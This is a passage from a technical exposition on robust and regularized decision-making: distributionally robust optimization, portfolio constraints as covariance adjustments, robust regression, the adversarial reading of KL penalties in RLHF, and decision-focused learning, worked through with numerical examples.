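Operations researchers apply the same idea to whole decision problems. As before, h(x; ξ) is the cost of decision x when the random quantity turns out to be ξ. Plain empirical optimization chooses the x with the lowest average cost on the recorded data. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) solves

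min over x of max over Q in 𝒜 of E_Q[h(x; ξ)],

where 𝒜 is the ambiguity set, the set of distributions that the decision-maker treats as possible. Since h is a cost, the imaginary opponent now maximizes. Liu and colleagues trace the approach to work by Scarf in 1958.

Some ambiguity sets contain every distribution with a given mean and spread. Lam (2021), in *On the Impossibility of Statistically Improving Empirical Optimization*, points out that such sets discard part of the data, so the decision may not approach the best one even with unlimited observations. A ball around the recorded distribution P̂ is more common, and contains every distribution Q within a radius η of P̂.

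In a divergence ball, the distance is the average of φ(Q/P̂) over the recorded data, where φ is convex and φ(1) = 0. Setting φ(t) = t log t − t + 1 gives the KL divergence, and φ(t) = (t − 1)² gives the chi-squared distance. Such a ball can only reweight recorded outcomes. For a bakery with ten days of records, the worst case may count the quietest days double, but it can't include a day busier than any so far. In a Wasserstein ball, the distance is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. A radius of 2 loaves lets demand shift by 2 on every recorded day, or by 20 on one day in ten.

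Which ball is better depends on what is wrong with the data. According to *Holistic Robust Data-Driven Decisions* (Bennouna and Van Parys, 2022), KL balls protect efficiently against sampling error but can fail when the measurements are slightly noisy, because a tiny shift in every value can make the KL divergence infinite. Wasserstein balls handle such shifts well, but covering sampling error as well may require too large a ball. Collecting more data does not remove noise or corrupted records, so Bennouna and Van Parys combine two distances in a single set. On real stock data, this set gave a better trade-off between risk and return than the alternatives they tested.

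For a small KL ball, the worst case has a simple approximation. In terms of payoffs, the lowest mean in a ball of radius η equals the maximum, over all θ, of the multiplier value minus θη. When θ is large, the multiplier value is close to the mean minus variance/(2θ). The best θ is then √(variance/(2η)), and the worst case is about

mean − √(2η · variance).

For costs, the penalty is added instead of subtracted. The gamble has a variance of 25, so a radius of 0.02 lowers its value from 5 to 4, equal to the sure payment. The exact calculation gives the same answer to two decimal places. Other divergences change only the constant under the square root.

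A ball is more conservative than a multiplier with the same worst distribution. At θ = 20, that distribution gives the gamble a 38% chance of winning. The smallest ball that includes it has a radius of 0.03. With that ball, the gamble is worth 3.8 and the rule rejects it. The multiplier rule adds back a penalty of 0.6 and accepts the gamble.

Under the same approximation, a ball of radius k²/(2n), where n is the number of observations, gives a penalty of k standard errors of the average. DRO with this radius therefore ranks options almost exactly as the lower confidence bounds of the previous section do.

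For the Wasserstein ball, the penalty is the radius times the steepest rate at which the cost changes with ξ. Lam gives this as an exact formula when the cost is convex in ξ and ξ can take any value. Suppose the bakery loses 3 for each loaf it is short and 1 for each loaf it fails to sell. The steepest rate is 3 whatever quantity it bakes, so a ball of radius η adds 3η to the cost of every quantity, as a fixed safety margin would. The bakery therefore bakes the same number of loaves as before. In regression, however, the steepest rate depends on the fitted coefficients, so the ball acts as a regularizer.

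Constraints and penalties can also make a decision cautious, without optimizing against a worst case. A fund manager can cap every holding at 5% of the portfolio, or subtract a penalty for each departure from a market index. The cap is a hard limit, while the penalty allows a large holding if its estimated return is high enough. Both are easy to apply and explain, but a uniform cap or penalty has the same drawback as a single β.

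### How large to make the set

The traditional approach is to choose a set that contains the true distribution with, say, 95% probability. With at least that probability, the worst-case cost over the set is an upper bound on the true cost of whatever decision the optimizer picks. Unlike separate 95% bounds on each decision, this guarantee holds however many decisions the optimizer compares, because a set that contains the true distribution gives a valid bound for all of them at once.

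Such sets tend to be very large. Liu and colleagues explain that when ξ has d > 2 components, the radius of a Wasserstein ball that covers the true distribution shrinks only in proportion to n^(−1/d). With ten components, halving the radius takes about a thousand times as much data. A divergence ball around a finite set of records can't contain a continuous distribution unless it contains every distribution.

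Much smaller balls, such as one with radius k²/(2n), can still give a valid bound on cost even though they don't contain the true distribution. The guarantee then needs extra conditions on how varied the possible decisions are. *Robust Sample Average Approximation* (2014) instead builds the set from the distributions that a goodness-of-fit test does not reject.

More recent methods calibrate the set on past forecasting errors. *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (Zhao, Jiang and Qi, 2026) starts with any fixed forecasting model and measures its errors on held-out cases. For 95% coverage with 99 held-out cases, the set's radius is the 95th smallest error. If that error is 20 loaves, the bakery plans for the worst demand within 20 loaves of its forecast. This is robust optimization, which predates DRO and uses a set of outcomes instead of a set of distributions.

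The next outcome falls inside the set with a probability of at least 95%, however poor the forecasting model, provided that the new case is exchangeable with the old ones. Exchangeable means that their order carries no information, which rules out a trend or a sudden change. The 95% is also an average over all situations, so the bakery might have 97% coverage on ordinary days and far less before a holiday. No method can guarantee 95% in every situation without further assumptions. Better forecasts shrink the radius of the set, which lowers the upper bound on the performance lost to robustness, because that bound is proportional to the radius.

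Coverage of 95% is a convention and needn't give the best decision. Suppose the bakery forecasts a demand of 100 loaves, its errors are normal with a standard deviation of 10, and it still loses 3 per missing loaf and 1 per unsold one. Planning for the worst demand within λ loaves of the forecast means baking 100 + λ/2 loaves.

| Plan | Loaves baked | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Bake the forecast | 100 | 16.0 |
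| Guard against 82% of outcomes | 107 | 12.7 |
| Guard against 95% of outcomes | 110 | 13.3 |

The middle row is the best possible plan. Caution helps a lot here, but only because the bakery started from a single forecast, which doesn't account for shortages costing more than leftovers. A bakery that knew the full distribution of demand would bake 107 loaves without an ambiguity set.

Zhou and Zhu (2025), in *When Robustness Meets Conservativeness*, suggest looking at regret directly when choosing the radius. For each radius, they compute the average regret on n held-out cases, measured against the best decision in hindsight, and report

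(n/(n + 1)) · average regret + B/(n + 1),

where B is the largest regret possible. With 49 cases, an average of 10 and a B of 100, this gives 11.8. On average the reported figure is at least as high as the true expected regret, and a similar formula bounds the chance that the outcome falls outside the set. They tested four problems: a linear program, an inventory problem, a portfolio and a shortest path. Three standard ways of fixing coverage at 95% rarely missed the outcome but had high regret. In the inventory and portfolio problems, some small sets were worse on both counts than larger ones, as in the bakery example.

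The guarantee applies to a radius that the user fixes in advance. Someone who computes the figure for many radii and takes the lowest is again choosing a winner by its estimate. The curse remains, though it should be milder than before because the search covers a short list of radii instead of every possible decision.

### Whether robust decisions have lower regret

Optimizing for the worst case can make decisions too cautious. Bennouna and Van Parys note that a predictor that assigns every decision an infinite cost would satisfy any guarantee of this kind but be useless for choosing between decisions. Zhou and Zhu give another example. In financial terms, an investor can take a position of limited size in any combination of assets, and the vector of returns may lie up to a distance λ from its estimated mean. The robust position is the same as the ordinary one while λ is smaller than the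 length of the estimated mean vector, and is to invest nothing once λ is larger, so increasing λ does not reduce the position gradually.

Robust decisions can also have higher regret than ordinary ones. *A Statistical Perspective on Linear Programs with Uncertain Parameters* (Hong and Lam, 2015) gives an example that amounts to investing two units of money. A risky project takes at most one unit and returns θ, while a safe project returns 1 per unit. The true θ is 2, so the best choice is to put one unit in each project, which returns 3 instead of the 2 from putting both in the safe project. The investor has to estimate θ from 20 observations with a standard deviation of 5. Using their average leads to the wrong choice 19% of the time, while using the lower confidence limit, as robust optimization recommends here, leads to it 77% of the time.

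Hong and Lam acknowledge that this value of θ is unfavorable to robust optimization. If θ were 0.5, the safe project would be better, and the error rates would be about 2% for the robust investor and 33% for the other investor. The robust investor wrongly rejects the safe project less often but wrongly chooses it more often. Robust optimization ignores gains the investor forgoes, which is why Hong and Lam also consider minimizing worst-case regret.

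Their example uses 20 observations, but Lam proved that even with more data, a carefully tuned amount of caution can't do better under standard conditions. The theorem covers DRO with balls that shrink as the data grow, and regularization, which adds a penalty on the decision to the average loss.

The argument is easiest to see with a single decision variable. Let x* be the best decision and x̂ the one that plain empirical optimization chooses. A cautious method of strength λ chooses approximately x̂ + λK, where K describes how caution shifts the decision. If the expected cost is smooth, then near x* the regret grows with the square of the distance, and for some curvature c it is about

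(c/2)(x̂ − x* + λK)² = (c/2)(x̂ − x*)² + (c/2)λ²K² + cλK(x̂ − x*).

The term (c/2)(x̂ − x*)² is the regret of plain empirical optimization, and caution adds the other two terms. The term (c/2)λ²K² is always positive. The term cλK(x̂ − x*) averages zero, because x̂ is as likely to be too high as too low, so it only makes the regret more variable. If λ shrinks faster than 1/√n, both added terms become negligible. If it shrinks more slowly, they eventually dominate. If it shrinks at the rate 1/√n, caution makes the regret both higher on average and more variable, so even someone who particularly dislikes large regrets has no reason to prefer it.

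In the earlier bakery example with squared costs and ten days of records, the expected regret is 2.5. If the bakery always bakes one loaf fewer than the average suggests, it rises to 3.5.

A little regularization is well known to improve the average accuracy of a regression. Lam explains that this is consistent with the result above because the improvement is inversely proportional to the square of the number of observations, while the regret is inversely proportional to the number of observations. With ten times the data, the regret falls to a tenth and the improvement to a hundredth.

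The theorem concerns regret, and DRO can still reduce disappointment. Its worst-case cost can serve as a reliable upper bound, which helps a manager who has to commit to a budget. Liu and colleagues show that when ξ can take only finitely many values, DRO with a KL ball gives the least conservative bound of its kind that holds for all decisions at once.

Lam's conditions are also fairly demanding. The cost must be smooth, and the decision must respond smoothly to the data, which excludes choices between separate options such as the two investments above. The number of decision variables must stay fixed as the data grow, though Lam notes that shrinkage can still help someone who has many similar problems to solve at once, each with little data. The amount of caution must go to zero as data accumulate, and the records must be independent draws from the distribution the decision will face. Elmachtoub,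 Lam and colleagues (2023) add in *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* that the comparison doesn't cover misspecified models or decisions that depend on context.

Caution often helps when samples are small. In the retail inventory tests of *A Distributionally Robust Optimization Approach to Quick Response Models under Demand Uncertainty* (2025), averaged over 50 trials at each sample size, an ambiguity set based on moments of demand gave the highest profit when data were scarce, and a Wasserstein ball also beat plain empirical optimization. *Robust Sample Average Approximation* reports a similar pattern for inventories and portfolios. In small and moderate samples, its method was much more stable than empirical optimization, with comparable or better performance, and in large samples the two were about the same. But protection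 doesn't always raise the average. In a knapsack test by Zhao and colleagues, the conformal method earned 23% to 98% more than two other robust methods, but slightly less than a forecast with no protection.

Gotoh and colleagues found that, with a finite sample, departing somewhat from plain empirical optimization generally improves the expected result, but that the departure may have to be optimistic. The optimistic version evaluates each decision under favourable distributions instead of adverse ones. Whether optimism or pessimism does better depends on the problem, so a gain in average performance doesn't show that caution itself caused it.

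Pessimism reliably makes the decision less sensitive to errors in the model. *Worst-case sensitivity* (2020) measures this sensitivity as the rate at which the worst-case cost rises as the ambiguity set begins to grow from zero size. Gotoh and colleagues show that optimistic decisions are always more sensitive than plain ones. Small reductions in sensitivity also add little to the expected cost. In related work that Lam describes, a small amount of caution λ raises the expected cost in proportion to λ² but lowers the variance of the cost in proportion to λ.

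This matters most when the future differs from the data. If demand is about to change, more records of past demand only make the bakery surer of the wrong quantity, and an ambiguity set that shrinks with the number of records stops protecting it. The radius then has to reflect how far demand might move, which the bakery can't learn from old records alone. RLHF always has this problem because training changes the responses.

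Besides being large enough, the set must distinguish the doubtful options from the others. In the earlier dose example, the fitted line's typical error of 6% came almost entirely from the narrow drop in true benefit near a dose of 1. Suppose the analyst guards against every benefit curve that has a typical error of at most 6% from the line and never falls below zero. This set contains the true curve, but it also contains curves with a similarly narrow drop to zero at 0.5 or any other dose. The worst-case benefit is therefore zero at every dose, so the rule gives the analyst no reason to prefer one dose to another.

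## When a constraint on the decision equals a change to the estimate

Caps, penalties and ambiguity sets leave the estimate unchanged. In some cases, changing the estimate instead leads to exactly the same decision. That change shows what kind of error the cap, penalty or set guards against, so we can then ask whether the data are likely to contain such errors.

### Forbidding short sales

A fund manager who wants the least risky portfolio needs an estimate S of the covariance matrix, which contains the variance of each asset's return and the covariance of each pair of returns. The manager then chooses weights w that sum to 1 and minimize the portfolio's variance, Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢ Sᵢⱼ wⱼ. Some weights usually come out negative. A negative weight is a short sale, in which the manager borrows an asset and sells it, and gains if its price falls.

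Many funds forbid short sales, and their portfolios often do better as a result. This is puzzling because, when one common factor drives most returns, the portfolio with the lowest true risk contains large short positions. Jagannathan and Ma (2002), in *Risk Reduction in Large Portfolios*, explained this by showing that the ban has the same effect as changing the sample covariance matrix S.

Suppose asset A has a variance of 1, asset B has a variance of 4, and their estimated covariance is 1.5. The lowest-variance unrestricted portfolio has 125% in A and −25% in B, with a variance of 0.875. The short position helps because B tends to move in the same direction as A but further, so a small bet against B cancels part of A's movement. If short positions are banned, the manager puts everything in A and the variance is 1.

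The ban gives each asset a Lagrange multiplier λᵢ, which measures how strongly the ban binds for that asset and is zero for every asset in the portfolio. At the constrained optimum, every asset satisfies

Σⱼ Sᵢⱼ wⱼ − λᵢ = λ₀.

The sum is the asset's covariance with the portfolio, and λ₀ is the same for all assets. In the example, A's covariance with the portfolio is 1 and B's is 1.5, so λ₀ is 1, λ_A is 0 and λ_B is 0.5. Now subtract the multipliers from the matrix:

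S̃ᵢⱼ = Sᵢⱼ − λᵢ − λⱼ.

Under S̃, the covariance of asset i with the same portfolio is Σⱼ Sᵢⱼ wⱼ − λᵢ − Σⱼ λⱼwⱼ, because the weights add up to 1. The last sum is zero because each asset has either a zero weight or a zero multiplier. The covariance is therefore λ₀ for every asset, and equal covariances are the condition for minimum variance without the ban. Jagannathan and Ma also prove that S̃ is a valid covariance matrix. In the example, the covariance between A and B falls from 1.5 to 1, and B's variance falls from 4 to 3. An unrestricted optimizer given these numbers puts 100% in A.

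The ban therefore acts like lowering the covariances of the assets the manager would otherwise have shorted. Those assets tend to have the highest estimated covariances, which are the most likely to be too high by chance. If returns are normally distributed, S̃ is the maximum likelihood estimate among all covariance matrices that imply no short positions. In the example, B moves by an estimated 1.5 for each 1 that A moves, and S̃ is the best fit that keeps this figure at or below 1. The manager could thus get the same portfolio by imposing the ban when estimating the matrix. The choice still matters to anyone else who uses the matrix, because B's variance is 4 in the original estimate and 3 in S̃.

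A cap on holdings does the opposite and raises the covariances of the assets that reach it. Jagannathan, Ma and Zhang, in *A Note on “Risk reduction in large portfolios”*, later corrected the formula for caps, which had omitted a term that lowers every entry of the matrix by the same amount. This term changes the variance of every portfolio equally, so it doesn't affect which portfolio is chosen, but S̃ is not the maximum likelihood estimate without it. The original propositions still hold, and the error didn't affect the result on short sales.

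Whether the ban helps depends on how much of the high covariance is real. Jagannathan and Ma simulated returns that roughly matched the covariance structure of stocks on the New York Stock Exchange. With 300 stocks and 360 months of data, the ban lowered the portfolio's true standard deviation by 25%. With unlimited data, the ban raised that standard deviation by 79%. The ban stopped helping at about 450 months of data for 300 stocks, and at about 120 months for 30 stocks.

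They also tested real portfolios. Each April for about thirty years, starting in 1968, they drew 500 large US stocks at random, estimated the covariances from the previous 60 months, and held the resulting portfolio for a year. With the ordinary sample covariances and a ban on short sales, the returns had an annual standard deviation of 12.4%, compared with 17.5% for equal holdings of all 500 stocks. A shrinkage estimator without the ban lowered this to 10.8%.

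If the manager also estimates expected returns, the constraints act on those estimates as well. Let μᵢ be the estimated return of asset i above the riskless rate, let θ be the weight the manager puts on return relative to risk, and let κᵢ be the multiplier for a cap. The optimality condition becomes

Σⱼ Sᵢⱼ wⱼ = θ · (μᵢ + λᵢ/θ − κᵢ/θ).

A binding cap on an asset has the same effect as lowering its estimated return, which is the right direction to correct for the optimizer's curse. In a test on 25 groups of stocks, a ban on short sales raised the annual Sharpe ratio (excess return divided by its standard deviation) of the return-seeking portfolio from 0.06 to 0.45. But the manager could have reached 0.60 without the ban by ignoring the estimated returns and minimizing variance.

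The correction implied by a cap on holdings can be larger for an asset whose return is easier to estimate. Suppose returns are uncorrelated, so each holding is proportional to the asset's estimated return divided by its variance. If an estimate of 6% leads to a holding of 12%, capping the holding at 5% has the same effect as cutting the estimate to 2.5%. An asset with the same estimate and twice the variance would have a holding of 6%, so the cap cuts its estimate only to 5%. Shrinkage would cut the second asset's estimate more, because its returns are noisier and their average is harder to estimate.

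### Robust regression as penalized regression

In regression, the decision is itself an estimate. A statistician who predicts an output y by a weighted sum b·x of several inputs has to choose the coefficients b, usually by minimizing the mean squared error on past records. A robust version minimizes the worst mean squared error over a Wasserstein ball. Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026), in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, derive its exact value when the inputs may shift, the outputs may not, and the ball limits the root-mean-square shift to η:

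( √(mean squared error) + η · ‖b‖ )².

Here ‖b‖ measures the size of the coefficients. The penalty arises because shifting a record's inputs by a distance t changes its error by at most t · ‖b‖. If the root-mean-square shift is at most η, the root-mean-square error can therefore grow by at most η · ‖b‖. The imaginary opponent reaches this limit by shifting each record's inputs in proportion to its existing error, in the direction that increases that error.

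Suppose one model has a root-mean-square error of 1.0 and coefficients of size 5, and another has an error of 1.2 and coefficients of size 2. Ordinary regression selects the first. With η = 0.1, the worst-case errors are 1.5 and 1.4, so robust regression selects the second. The penalty grows with the size of the coefficients because large coefficients make a prediction sensitive to small mistakes in the inputs.

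The penalty depends on how the ball measures shifts. If the size of a shift is its largest component, ‖b‖ is the sum of the absolute coefficients, and the method is the square-root lasso, which statisticians already used because it sets many coefficients to zero. It also lets them choose the strength of the penalty without knowing how noisy the outputs are. Stefansson and colleagues show that this property holds for a whole family of Wasserstein balls. They also report that a large enough radius makes every coefficient zero and that, when there are more coefficients than records, a small enough radius selects the smallest coefficients that fit the data exactly.

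The connection predates the current interest in DRO. *Distributionally Robust Learning* (2021) traces it to El Ghaoui and Lebret, who showed in 1997 that guarding against disturbances in the data leads to Tikhonov regularization, an established way of keeping coefficients small. The form of the penalty depends on which parts of the data may be wrong. For example, *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) gets the simple penalty on b by assuming, as Stefansson and colleagues do, that the outputs are certain.

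When someone later optimizes the fitted function, this kind of DRO belongs to the estimation stage and doesn't necessarily change what the optimizer chooses. In the earlier dose example, the penalty would make the fitted line less steep, but the line would still be highest at a dose of 1.

### The adversary implied by a KL penalty

A penalty on a policy can also be expressed as a change to the reward. *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka, 2021) proved that a policy that maximizes reward minus a convex penalty is also optimal, with no penalty, for a different reward chosen by an imaginary adversary. The adversary tries to make the best achievable reward low but is penalized for departing from the original reward function, and the penalty on the policy determines how heavily.

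Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, worked out what the adversary does under a KL penalty. Take a single prompt, and let Δ(y) be the amount that the adversary subtracts from the reward of response y. The adversary can choose any Δ that satisfies

Σ_y π_ref(y) · exp(Δ(y)/β) ≤ 1.

This limit forces the adversary to raise some rewards in order to lower others. To find the worst choice against a given policy π, let Q(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(Δ(y)/β), so that Δ(y) = β · log(Q(y)/π_ref(y)). The average amount subtracted from the policy's reward is then

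E_π[Δ] = β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) − β · KL(π ‖ Q).

The adversary wants this average to be as large as possible. The last term can't be negative when Q adds up to at most 1, and it vanishes when Q = π. The worst change is therefore

Δ(y) = β · log(π(y)/π_ref(y)),

which leaves the policy with an average reward of E_π[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref). That is the usual RLHF objective, so a policy that maximizes it also maximizes its worst-case reward against this adversary.

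The adversary lowers the reward of any response that training has made more likely and raises the reward of any response that training has made less likely. For the optimal policy, the earlier formula π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)/Z gives Δ(y) = r(y) − β · log Z. Subtracting this from r(y) leaves β · log Z for every response. (The same identity also recovers rewards from a trained policy. As *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) explains, this is the basis of direct preference optimization, which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.)

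Suppose there are three possible responses, with β = 1. Then Z is 0.5 + 0.4e + 0.1e³, or about 3.60, and its logarithm is 1.28.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Trained policy | Adversary's change | Reward after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.5 | 0 | 0.14 | +1.28 | 1.28 |
| Detailed | 0.4 | 1 | 0.30 | +0.28 | 1.28 |
| Unusual | 0.1 | 3 | 0.56 | −1.72 | 1.28 |

The rewards in the last column are equal because, if one response were still better after the adversary's change, the policy could gain by giving it more often. If the policy always gave the unusual response, the adversary could lower that response's reward by log 10, or 2.30, leaving 0.70. Staying with the reference policy also earns 0.70 on average, because the adversary's worst change is then zero.

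Brekelmans and colleagues show the same pattern in a small grid world, where an agent earns 5 for reaching a goal and loses 1 for stepping into water. In the square next to the goal, the adversary lowers the reward for moving to the goal and raises the reward for moving towards the water. A stronger penalty makes the policy robust to larger changes but lowers the value the policy can guarantee.

This equivalence is weaker than the one for short sales. A manager can give S̃ to an ordinary optimizer and get the constrained portfolio. But training a policy on the rewards in the last column, without a penalty, would not favor any policy, because every policy earns 1.28. No other fixed reward would reproduce the trained policy either, since without a penalty, mixing responses is optimal only when their rewards are tied, and then any other mix of them earns the same reward.

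### Which errors the penalty guards against

The adversary can subtract at most β · log(1/π_ref(y)) from a response's reward. In the example, this limit is 0.69 for the plain response, 0.92 for the detailed one and 2.30 for the unusual one. It would be 13.8 for a response with a reference probability of one in a million. The limit doesn't depend on how many human comparisons each reward is based on.

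Suppose raters have compared the plain and unusual responses so often that those two rewards are certain, but the reward for the detailed response may be up to 2 too high. The cautious choice is to give the unusual response every time, which earns 3, while the policy in the table could average as little as 1.37. Now suppose the reward for the unusual response may be up to 4 too high and the other two are certain. The cautious choice is the detailed response, which earns 1, while the policy in the table could average as little as −0.26. The KL penalty produces the same policy in both situations, because the estimated rewards, the reference policy and β are the same.

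The guarantee of 1.28 also doesn't cover an ordinary kind of error. If the unusual response is really worth 1 instead of 3 and the other rewards are correct, the policy averages 0.86. The adversary could not make that change, because it lowers one reward without raising any other. Since rewards in RLHF have no natural zero, we can bring the error within the adversary's limit by adding 0.49 to all the true rewards, but the guarantee for the original rewards then falls by 0.49, to 0.79.

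The penalty matches the data better when the reference policy wrote the answers that raters compared, but the match is still loose. In that case, a response that is 100 times rarer under the reference policy appears in about a hundredth as many comparisons. If the reward model had to learn each response's reward separately, the standard error for the rarer response would be about ten times as large. However, the most that the adversary can subtract only triples, from 2.3 to 6.9 with β = 1, as the reference probability falls from 0.1 to 0.001. Ten times as many comparisons would cut every standard error by about two thirds, but they would not weaken the adversary unless the developers also lowered β.

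The same policy can correspond to different adversaries. Instead of penalizing distance from a reference policy, engineers sometimes add a bonus for entropy, which measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability. With three responses, this bonus differs from a KL penalty towards equal probabilities only by a constant, so both lead to the same policy. Suppose that policy gives the responses probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and the weight on the bonus or penalty is 1. Under the KL version, the adversary raises the first two rewards by 0.51 and 0.11 and lowers the third by 0.41. Under the entropy version, it raises all three, by 1.61, 1.20 and 0.69. Brekelmans and colleagues find the entropy result unsatisfying, because robustness to higher rewards is of little use, and they reasonably prefer the KL version for analysis.

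An adversarial interpretation is therefore not evidence that a penalty addresses the errors in a particular reward model. Wang and colleagues describe KL control as a last-resort hedge that limits the damage from a faulty reward without repairing it. Their view is compatible with the equivalence, because training with the penalty amounts to training against altered rewards, but the alterations do not depend on where the reward model is wrong. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) accordingly gives uncertainty about the reward its own coefficient, separate from the one on the policy's distance from the reference.

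### Constraints on top of good estimates

If a constraint has roughly the same effect as improving the estimate, imposing it after the estimate has been improved may help little or do harm. Researchers in finance have tested this directly, using decades of returns.

In Jagannathan and Ma's tests on 500 stocks, a ban on short sales raised the standard deviation of the shrinkage portfolio from 10.8% to 12.3%, about the same as that of the sample-covariance portfolio under the ban. In their simulation with 300 stocks and 360 months, estimating the covariances from a one-factor model cut the portfolio's true standard deviation by 59% compared with using sample covariances, with short sales allowed in both cases. Adding the ban to the one-factor portfolio reduced the improvement to 27%.

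Milder limits than a complete ban on short positions might combine better with a good estimate. *Risk Reduction and Efficiency Increase in Large Portfolios* (Zhao, Ledoit and Jiang, 2021) reports tests of several limits on the total size of short positions. The tests used the 1,000 largest eligible US stocks, estimated covariances from the previous 1,250 trading days, and rebuilt the portfolios every 21 trading days from 1986 to 2018. One estimator was nonlinear shrinkage, which corrects each of the covariance matrix's main directions of variation by a different amount. The tests also included a model that lets variances and correlations change over time, both with and without shrinkage. The table gives the annual standard deviation of the minimum-variance portfolios, in percent.

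| Covariance estimate | No limit | Shorts up to 50% | Shorts up to 30% | No shorts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample covariances | 13.54 | 9.27 | 9.37 | 10.94 |
| Nonlinear shrinkage | 8.81 | 9.13 | 9.41 | 10.98 |
| Time-varying model | 10.51 | 8.52 | 8.35 | 8.62 |
| Time-varying model with shrinkage | 8.16 | 8.11 | 8.10 | 8.53 |

A moderate limit greatly improved the portfolios built from the two estimates without shrinkage. It made the portfolio that used only nonlinear shrinkage somewhat riskier and lowered the risk of the best portfolio by at most 0.06 percentage points. The limits did more harm when the portfolio also had to favour profitable companies. With the best estimate, the ratio of average return to standard deviation fell from 1.79 with no limit to 1.72, 1.62 and 1.20 as the limits became stricter. With the sample covariances, however, a 50% limit raised the ratio from 0.94 to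 1.43.

Zhao, Ledoit and Jiang prove that a limit on short positions is again equivalent to a change in the covariance matrix, for the time-varying model as well. They explain the difference in performance by the number of quantities that each method can adjust. The manager sets a single limit for the whole portfolio, while nonlinear shrinkage makes as many separate corrections as there are stocks and chooses their sizes from the data. (Ledoit helped to develop the shrinkage method, but the earlier results from Jagannathan and Ma point the same way.)

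Limits can still help if the improved estimate has large errors. In simulations with 1,000 stocks, the best possible limit reduced the risk of the time-varying portfolio with shrinkage from 3.69% to 3.66%, but finding that limit required knowing the true covariances. With only 500 days of data for 1,000 stocks, the time-varying model became unreliable. Nonlinear shrinkage alone then did better without an effective limit, but combining it with the time-varying model did better under a tight limit.

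Fund managers often have no choice about the limit, because a regulator, a lender or a promise to investors imposes it. A better estimate may still be worthwhile. Under a 30% limit, moving from the sample covariances to the best estimate lowered the risk from 9.37% to 8.10%. Under a complete ban, it lowered the risk from 10.94% to 8.53%, but nearly all of that gain came from letting the variances and correlations change over time. Nonlinear shrinkage alone gave a risk of 10.98%, slightly worse than no shrinkage.

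## Fitting the estimate to the decision it will serve

Nonlinear shrinkage improved the covariance estimates, but a manager who could not sell short gained nothing from the improvement. The value of a more accurate estimate depends on the decision rule that uses it. Decision-focused learning therefore trains a predictor on the quality of the resulting decisions instead of on its prediction error.

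A simple model has to be wrong somewhere, and decision-focused learning moves the error to where it does least harm. It differs from conservatism, which makes the choice depend less on estimates that may be too high, and it gives no protection against errors that the data do not reveal.

### Training on regret

Suppose a commuter can ride a train, which always takes 30 minutes, or drive, which takes longer in the rain. The four levels of rain are equally common, and the commuter predicts the driving time with a straight line. The table compares three such lines, in minutes.

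| Rain | True driving time | Least squares | Line A | Line B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 10.4 | 14 | −23 |
| Light | 22 | 26.8 | 20 | 2 |
| Moderate | 24 | 43.2 | 26 | 27 |
| Heavy | 74 | 59.6 | 32 | 52 |
| Root-mean-square error | | 13.1 | 21.3 | 26.2 |
| Average regret | | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |

The least-squares line fits best, but in moderate rain it leads the commuter to take the train when driving would be 6 minutes faster. Line A underestimates the drive in heavy rain by 42 minutes but still leads to the right choice every day. *Decision-Focused Learning* (Liu, 2026) gives a similar example with scattered data, in which using the line that fits much better means switching routes at the wrong point.

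Elmachtoub and Grigas turned this idea into a training method in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"* (2017). Let c be the list of true costs, ĉ the list of predicted costs, and w*(ĉ) the decision that would be best if the predictions were right. Their loss is the regret from acting on the prediction:

c · w*(ĉ) − c · w*(c).

This loss is hard to minimize. In moderate rain it is zero for any predicted driving time below 30 minutes and 6 for any above. Its slope is therefore zero almost everywhere, and a training algorithm that follows the slope has no direction to go in. Elmachtoub and Grigas replaced it with a convex surrogate, which they call SPO+:

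max over w of { (c − 2ĉ) · w } + 2ĉ · w*(c) − c · w*(c).

The surrogate is never smaller than the regret. This follows from splitting the cost of the chosen decision, c · w*(ĉ), into (c − 2ĉ) · w*(ĉ) and 2ĉ · w*(ĉ). The first part is at most the maximum of (c − 2ĉ) · w over w. The second is at most 2ĉ · w*(c), because w*(ĉ) has the lowest predicted cost.

For the commuter in moderate rain, the surrogate is 2 · max(0, d − 27), where d is the predicted driving time. It is zero up to 27 minutes, halfway between the two true times, and reaches 6 at 30 minutes, where the regret jumps to 6. In heavy rain it is zero only if d is at least 52. The surrogate is therefore zero only when the prediction leads to the right choice by a sufficient margin. In two-class classification it becomes the hinge loss, the standard loss for support vector machines. Liu and Grigas (2021), in *Risk Bounds and Calibration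 for a Smart Predict-then-Optimize Method*, worked out how close a predictor's surrogate loss must be to the lowest possible value to guarantee a given level of regret.

A straight line with zero surrogate loss has to rise by at least 25 minutes from moderate to heavy rain, so it must predict −23 minutes or less on dry days. Line B is one of these lines, and it is useless as a forecast. Anyone who only wants to know how long the drive takes gets a worse answer, so by the test from the first section, the method has changed the estimate.

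Line A shows that low regret on the records does not guarantee good decisions when travel times change. Suppose engineering works slow the train to 35 minutes. Line A still predicts 32 minutes for the drive in heavy rain, so the commuter drives, which takes 74 minutes. Line A's average regret rises to 9.75 minutes, compared with 2.75 for the least-squares line. Line B happens to avoid this problem because of its margin, but that margin depends on the gap between the recorded travel times, not on how uncertain they are.

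Tan, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated Learning and Robust Optimization*, list the errors that decision-focused training leaves in place. Small samples produce noisy predictors, omitted variables produce bias, conditions can change after training, and the realized cost is random. When the options are discrete, a small error near the point where the best option changes can lead to a completely different decision. The optimizer's curse also remains, because training selects the predictor with the lowest recorded regret, which tends to understate that predictor's true regret.

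### When separate estimation does better

Elmachtoub and colleagues (2023) compared training a model on regret with fitting the model first and optimizing afterwards. They proved that training on regret leads to regret at least as low when the model is misspecified, but to higher regret when the model is correct and there is enough data.

They compared three methods for choosing a decision w when the cost depends on w and on a random quantity such as demand. Separate estimation, the ordinary estimate-then-optimize approach, fits a model by maximum likelihood and then chooses the best decision under that model. Integrated estimation uses the same family of models but selects the parameters whose recommended decision would have cost least on the recorded data. Plain empirical optimization uses no model.

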